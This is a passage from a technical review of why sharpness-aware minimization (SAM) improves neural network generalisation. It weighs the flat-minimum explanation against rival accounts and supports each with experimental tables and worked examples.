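Lowering sharpness with SAM could reduce error even if sharpness and error correlate weakly across models. Suppose SAM cuts a plain network's sharpness from 10 to 5 and its error from 25% to 20%, and an augmented network's sharpness from 40 to 20 and its error from 18% to 15%. SAM lowers both quantities in each network, but τ across the four networks is −0.33 because augmentation raises sharpness and lowers error. A strong correlation would not show that lowering sharpness helps either, since a third factor such as the learning rate could drive both sharpness and error.

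Interventions are more informative, but SAM changes more than sharpness, and the interventions in earlier sections gave conflicting results. Augmentation improved a ViT while raising its λ_max, and SAM lowered λ_max in language models while worsening their loss.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares training methods under tighter control, with every method starting from the same weights and seeing the data in the same order for each of ten seeds. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using two sharpness measures that certain layer-wise rescalings do not affect. A higher relative flatness, despite the name, means a sharper minimum.

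| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 98% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest network performed worst, and SAM itself made the minimum sharper by both measures. The paper reports broadly similar results for vision Transformers. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, SAM slightly lowered the ResNet's Fisher–Rao norm, from 0.48 to 0.43, and raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. So whether SAM lowers sharpness depends on the measure and the dataset.

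Confidence may explain much of this ranking, because the relative flatness measure, like the Gauss-Newton curvature of a language model, shrinks towards zero as predictions become certain. A plain network that fits every training image with near certainty would look flat for that reason alone, whereas SAM and augmentation tend to keep the training loss higher. The paper instead proposes that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function has to be. In one test, small networks learned to separate two rings of points. The minima were sharper when the rings were closer together, but every network still classified all the test points correctly.

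*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) directly tested whether flatness is enough for a model to generalise. The experiments used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to generalise. Transformers with one or two layers learned to add two numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 97 or 113, training on 30% of the possible pairs. Harwani trained them with SAM at nine radii, with weight decay, with both and with neither.

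None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they reached by far the flattest minima. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. In the one-layer network that divided by 113, SAM at its smallest radius gave a λ_max of 0.0007 and a validation accuracy of 31%, while weight decay alone gave 0.055 and 100%. Here too, extreme confidence may partly explain the flat networks' low λ_max, but λ_max would still be a poor predictor of generalisation.

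Harwani also built two small ReLU networks that show the same thing exactly. The inputs are d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. One network memorises the training examples, with a hidden unit for each, and outputs zero for all other inputs. The other has one unit for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs and is always right. For d = 10, 100 training examples and weights at the same scale, the trace of the Hessian is 12 for both. The squared length of the weights is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the general one, which is why weight decay favours the general solution. If the training examples are spread evenly over the four combinations, λ_max is 0.12 for the memorising network and about 1 for the general one, so the memorising network is flatter by that measure.

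SAM helped when weight decay was present. It cut the number of epochs before generalisation by up to a factor of four, and larger radii generally helped more, up to a point. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the saving in computation was at most a factor of two. Harwani argues that a memorising solution becomes unstable at a lower curvature under SAM than under gradient descent. In the simplified analysis, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle wherever the curvature is below 20, while SAM with a moderate radius might need it to be below 10. As weight decay shrinks the memorising network's weights, its curvature rises and crosses SAM's threshold first.

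SAM also sped up generalisation in image and text classifiers, but Harwani could not isolate the cause there, and the proof does not cover attention or cross-entropy loss. Modular addition has an exact rule that weight decay helps a network find. The distinction between memorising and understanding may be less clear for natural images and text, so flatness could matter more for them than it did in these experiments.

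## If flatness is not the whole reason, why does SAM help?

Harwani's Transformers reached very flat minima with SAM alone but still failed to generalise, so SAM's gains elsewhere may come from something other than lower curvature. Several proposed explanations rely on details of the algorithm that the flat-minimum argument leaves out, such as the number of examples used to compute each uphill step.

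### Small batches

SAM's objective is defined by the small weight perturbation that most increases the loss over the whole training set, but in practice SAM computes each perturbation from a single batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that SAM barely works without this approximation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, always updating the weights with batches of 128 images. Perturbations computed from the same 128 images clearly lowered the test error, while random perturbations and those computed from the full training set helped only marginally.

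Choosing the worst nudge to the weights separately for each batch works best, but the theorem behind SAM suggests that sharing one nudge across all batches should work better. Separate nudges raise the average loss at least as much as a shared one, so the theorem's bound is loosest for them.

Smaller batches make SAM penalise disagreement between examples more strongly. Suppose a network has one weight and two training examples, whose gradients are +1 and −1. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch SAM has no direction to climb. If SAM uses one example for each uphill move, the gradient has size 1 for each example, and SAM penalises both gradients. In general, the average squared length of the gradient on a random batch of m examples is ‖g‖² + V/m, where g is the full gradient and V is the total variance of the single-example gradients. If ‖g‖² is 1 and V is 1,000, this is 8.8 for a batch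 of 128 and 1,001 for a single example. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) develops this idea into a theory in which gradient noise regularises sharpness.

That theory also gives a way to defend the flatness explanation. m-sharpness is the worst-case rise in loss for a batch of m examples, averaged over batches. In a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues found that m-sharpness tracked the gap between training and test performance better as m shrank. Perhaps earlier studies measured sharpness on too many examples at once.

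Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this with m = 128 on networks that fitted their training data perfectly. m-sharpness correctly ranked SAM ahead of ordinary training among networks trained with the same batch size, but it failed across batch sizes. SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100.

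They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Small batches make SAM's single uphill step more accurate, but taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably lower the test error. Small batches also change the behaviour of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values across a batch, but the gain remained when they replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately.

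They argue that SAM changes which of the many zero-loss solutions training finds. They proved this for a diagonal linear network, where smaller starting weights lead gradient descent to sparser solutions. SAM acts as if the starting weights had shrunk by a factor of about exp(−ρΔ), where Δ grows with the training loss added up over time. With n training examples, Δ is typically about n times larger for SAM with single examples than for full-batch SAM. If n is 100 and full-batch SAM has ρΔ = 0.02, its factor is 0.98, while the factor for SAM with single examples is 0.14. In a simulation, SAM with single examples generalised much better than ordinary training, and full-batch SAM did about as well as ordinary training. It is unknown how far this sparse regression result applies to Transformers.

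### Flattest networks that fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), who had earlier proved which kind of sharpness SAM lowers, asked in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* whether the flattest networks always generalise. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on the same task as Harwani's two constructed networks, multiplying the first two numbers in a list of 1s and −1s. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and used the version of SAM that lowers the trace, which uses one example per uphill move.

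| Two-layer network | Does every flattest network generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, and it makes memorising easy. If a unit's weights equal one training input with d entries and its bias is −(d − 1), the unit outputs 1 for that input and 0 for every other. Wen and colleagues proved that a memorising network made of such units can be as flat as any network that fits the data. When inputs have 30 entries and there are 100 training examples, the memorising network fails on practically all of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Another network that is equally flat is right on every input, as with Harwani's pair.

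The last row of the table is hard to explain by flatness alone. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest networks again fail to generalise, yet SAM found one that does. Something other than a low trace must have led to that network, and Wen and colleagues could not identify what. A defender of flatness can answer that the trace is only one measure of it, and that training may never reach the flat networks that fail. Flatness might also narrow the options while another preference, such as one for small weights, determines which network training finds. Transformers use layer normalisation too, but the version tested here omits the usual subtraction of the mean, and none of the networks had attention.

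### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

After standardising its input, a normalisation layer multiplies each component by a trained gain and adds a trained shift. These gains and shifts usually make up about 0.1% of a network's weights. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* tested a version of SAM whose uphill move changes only the gains and shifts, while the update still trains every weight. Among the lines of evidence that rival the flatness explanation, this is one of the few with extensive Transformer results.

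| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Full SAM | Normalisation-only SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.71% | 83.11% | 84.19% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 63.79% | 64.70% | 69.84% |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 | 64.37% | 66.58% | 69.13% |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet, Lion optimiser | 68.20% | 71.90% | 72.64% |

Perturbing a random 0.05% of the Wide ResNet's weights gave only 80.97% accuracy, so it matters which weights SAM perturbs. Perturbing only selected weights was not always better than perturbing all of them. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, one SAM variant reached 77.87% with the selected weights and 78.14% with all of them.

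The Wide ResNet trained with normalisation-only SAM was both sharper and more accurate than those trained with full SAM or ordinary training. The researchers measured adaptive sharpness by letting each weight change by up to about 0.5%. The loss rose by 0.201 after ordinary training, 0.139 after full SAM and 0.296 after normalisation-only SAM. Most of their other sharpness measures were consistent with this result, but not all.

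This is strong evidence against the claim that SAM helps only by lowering overall sharpness. Flatness in a few directions might still explain the benefit, because normalisation-only SAM lowers the worst loss over small changes to the gains and shifts. Testing that would need separate measurements, and we would still need to explain why those directions would matter so much.

### Low-rank features and silent neurons

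A network's features are the vectors that its layers compute for each input. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023), Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation in these vectors. SAM reduced the count in almost every network they examined. Halfway through ViT-B/16 it fell from 412 to 346, and halfway through one ViT-L/16 it fell from 387 to 250. But at one depth in the attention-free Mixer-B/16, it rose from 301 to 477.

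In a two-layer ReLU network, the algebra shows how SAM deactivates hidden units. SAM roughly adds ρ times the norm of the loss gradient to the loss. With squared error, that norm is the size of the error times the norm of ∇f, the gradient of the network's output, which depends on how strongly the hidden units respond. Each SAM step therefore includes a term that lowers the input to every active unit. If the data do not need a unit, its input eventually falls below zero for every example, and the unit outputs zero. In a test with 100 hidden units and a target that needed three, only 10 units remained active at the largest radius ρ. The weights grew at the same time, so the effect differs from that of weight decay.

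In a Vision Transformer fine-tuned to match images with captions, the fall in feature rank came mainly from the attention blocks, and SAM did not deactivate units in the multi-layer perceptrons. Andriushchenko and colleagues do not know how SAM lowers the rank in the attention blocks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested whether low rank helps by itself by forcing the last layer through a narrow bottleneck. The retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction between images and captions and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other, whereas SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Larger SAM radii also kept lowering the rank after they had begun to hurt accuracy. Low rank is therefore more likely to be a side effect than the reason for the gain, as they conclude. However, a fixed bottleneck is a crude substitute for SAM, which adapts the rank to the data at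 many layers.

### Noisy labels

SAM's largest gains come when some training labels are wrong. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and trained a ResNet-18. The best test accuracy during training was 52.48% with SGD and 69.47% with SAM when each uphill move was computed from one image. Test accuracy peaks long before the end of such a run and then falls as the network memorises the wrong labels, so sharpness at the end of training cannot explain SAM's higher peak.

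Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first. As their loss falls, so do their gradients, and the mislabelled examples take over. For a linear classifier, Baek and colleagues proved that SAM slows this down. If an example's margin is z (positive when the classifier fits the label), SAM multiplies its gradient by

(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z − C)), where C is ρ times the length of the input.

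With C = 1, SAM multiplies the gradient of an example with margin 3 by 2.5, but the gradient of an example with margin −3 by only 1.03. As a result, examples the classifier already fits, mostly the clean ones, keep their influence for longer.

In deep networks, this reweighting mattered little. Baek and colleagues applied SAM's uphill move separately to the prediction errors and to the Jacobian (the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights). Functional-SAM later used the same split to avoid the logit path in language models.

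| Training method, 30% wrong labels | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM on the prediction error only | 54.13% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| Full SAM | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8% |

Almost all of SAM's gain under label noise came from the Jacobian. For a two-layer linear network, the Jacobian part is approximately a penalty on the hidden activations and the last layer's weights. This keeps the outputs small, so clean examples never reach a negligible loss and mislabelled ones can't dominate. Adding that penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain. Without label noise, the penalty added about 1 point of accuracy and SAM added 8, so the penalty doesn't explain most of SAM's benefit in that setting.

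*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead argues that SAM is robust to wrong labels because it shrinks the gradients of mislabelled examples, and proposes a variant that shrinks them further. This robustness does not last through training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with 60% random labels, networks trained with SAM eventually fitted those labels too, and test error rose. These experiments used ResNets and smaller networks, so they do not show how SAM treats wrong labels in a Transformer.

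### Easy and hard features

Networks often rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the label and learn the others poorly. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM counteracts this. Suppose a classifier adds an easy feature with value 2 to a hard one with value 0.2, each with a last-layer weight of 1, and the correct label is positive. SAM's uphill move lowers the weights in proportion to the feature values. With a radius of 0.5, the easy feature's weight falls to 0.50 and the hard one's to 0.95.

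The classifier is less confident at the uphill point, so the example's influence on the update rises from 0.10 to 0.23. The hard feature also receives a larger share of that influence. Together, these changes multiply the learning signal by 2.2 for the hard feature and by 1.2 for the easy one.

To test this on images, Springer and colleagues trained networks on data with two features that usually occur together. They then trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal representations to see how well it could recover each feature.

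| Dataset | Hard feature | Error with SGD | Error with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender of the person pictured | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background of the photograph | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR joined to MNIST | The CIFAR image | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST joined to MNIST | The clothing image | 11.6% | 10.5% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM improved the easy feature as well as the hard one. In an artificial problem with a straight-line feature and a spiral one, applying either of the two effects alone improved the spiral feature, and applying both matched SAM restricted to the last layer.

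Reweighting is important here, whereas Baek and colleagues found, on different tasks, that it hardly matters in deep networks. On real images, Springer and colleagues could confirm the reweighting but not the shift in learning signal between features. Their explanation also mainly concerns data that differ from the training set. On ordinary test images from CelebA, SAM lowered the error only from 4.7% to 4.3%. Springer and colleagues used ResNet-18s and smaller networks, but *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* proves a similar evening-out in a simplified model with several attention heads.

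### SAM in the last few epochs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that SAM can help even when it is switched on only at the end of training. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five final epochs of SAM after SGD gave nearly the same test error as 200 epochs of SAM. λ_max fell just as quickly. When they used SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, a substantial gap to full SAM remained. These results are evidence against the idea that SAM helps by shaping what a network learns early on.

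They explain this by stability. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, B the batch size, η the learning rate and γ a constant describing how the gradient noise lines up with the curvature. In their simplified model, SAM can settle only at minima where

S(1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ).

Setting ρ to zero gives the condition for SGD. If the right-hand side is 100 and ρ²γ/B is 0.01, SGD can settle where S is 100, but SAM needs S to be at most 62. Since SGD tends to stop near its limit, switching to SAM makes the minimum unstable, and the weights leave it exponentially fast. The loss surface is less curved higher up, so the weights stay in the same valley and settle at a flatter point.

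This is the best recent evidence that flatness explains SAM's benefit, because sharpness and test error fall together within a few epochs. It also counts against explanations that depend on early learning, at least for clean images. But SAM changes the Jacobian and the activations in those same epochs too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

Dai and colleagues link SAM's success to dividing by the gradient's length, which lets it keep drifting along the minima. An older result from Andriushchenko and Flammarion complicates this account. They removed the division and retuned the radius, and test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.15%, compared with 3.94% for standard SAM and 4.75% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the two versions of SAM were almost equal. Dai and colleagues' proof covers small radii, so a larger radius may still permit some drift without the division.

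Applying SAM late in training has had mixed results with Transformers. Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting in a language model by using SAM for a little over 1% of its pretraining text, but nine epochs of fine-tuning with SAM hardly improved a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

### Could a better measure rescue flatness?

The flat-minimum idea never fixed a single definition of sharpness, so the failure of one measure does not refute it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' study of diagonal networks showed that the right measure can depend on the data. The rival explanations, including the Jacobian account of label noise, the ReLU result and the penalty on disagreement between examples, may also describe how SAM flattens the learned function. For example, shrinking the Jacobian usually lowers the curvature in the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which is built from products of the Jacobian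 with itself.

Almost any set of results will fit some measure of sharpness chosen afterwards. A measure that explains SAM's gains would have to be fixed in advance and rank networks correctly across batch sizes, augmentation and versions of SAM. In earlier tests, m-sharpness failed to do so across batch sizes, and the adaptive measure that had correlated best with test error in CIFAR experiments failed for normalisation-only SAM. A measure of functional sharpness might do better, but it would have to meet the same requirements.

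### Which explanations could apply to collapsed attention?

Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on an attention layer with collapsed entropy, so we can only infer their relevance there from how the layer works. SAM also improved TSMixer, which has no attention, so none of the explanations can depend on attention alone.

Feature balance seems unlikely to restore a layer whose attention has already collapsed. If one token receives 99.9% of the attention in a row and six others share the rest, each of the six receives about 0.02%, and the gradient to its value vector through that row shrinks in the same proportion. SAM can only amplify a signal that exists, so this effect is more plausible early in training, before attention concentrates on one token.

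The normalisation result relates more directly to attention, because in Transformers that normalise the input to each attention layer, the same gains scale both the queries and the keys. Raising every gain by 10% therefore raises the logits by about 21%, if the shifts are zero. When SAM perturbs the gains, it tests whether the loss is sensitive to the scale of the logits, which drives entropy collapse. A fully saturated attention row would hardly respond to this perturbation, but a row with two nearly tied tokens would respond strongly. The small-batch effect could also matter for such rows, since different inputs may push the same tie in opposite directions and cancel in a full-batch gradient. Perturbing the gains cannot explain SAM's success on Ilbert and colleagues' artificial forecasting problem if their model there had no normalisation layer, as its formula suggests.

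For that problem, the Jacobian account is the better candidate. When each channel attends only to itself, the model is a two-stage linear network, close to the kind that Baek and colleagues analysed, and the same algebra holds for squared error with a single output. SAM should then restrain the size of the intermediate vectors and of the output matrix W, which would limit the damage when a row picks the wrong channel. Attention entropy could still stay near zero throughout, as Ilbert and colleagues observed. The low-rank effect could also occur here, since SAM can reduce the rank of what an attention block adds to its input without changing where the block attends. Training Ilbert and colleagues' model with SAM applied only to the Jacobian, and recording entropy and validation loss, would test this inference directly.
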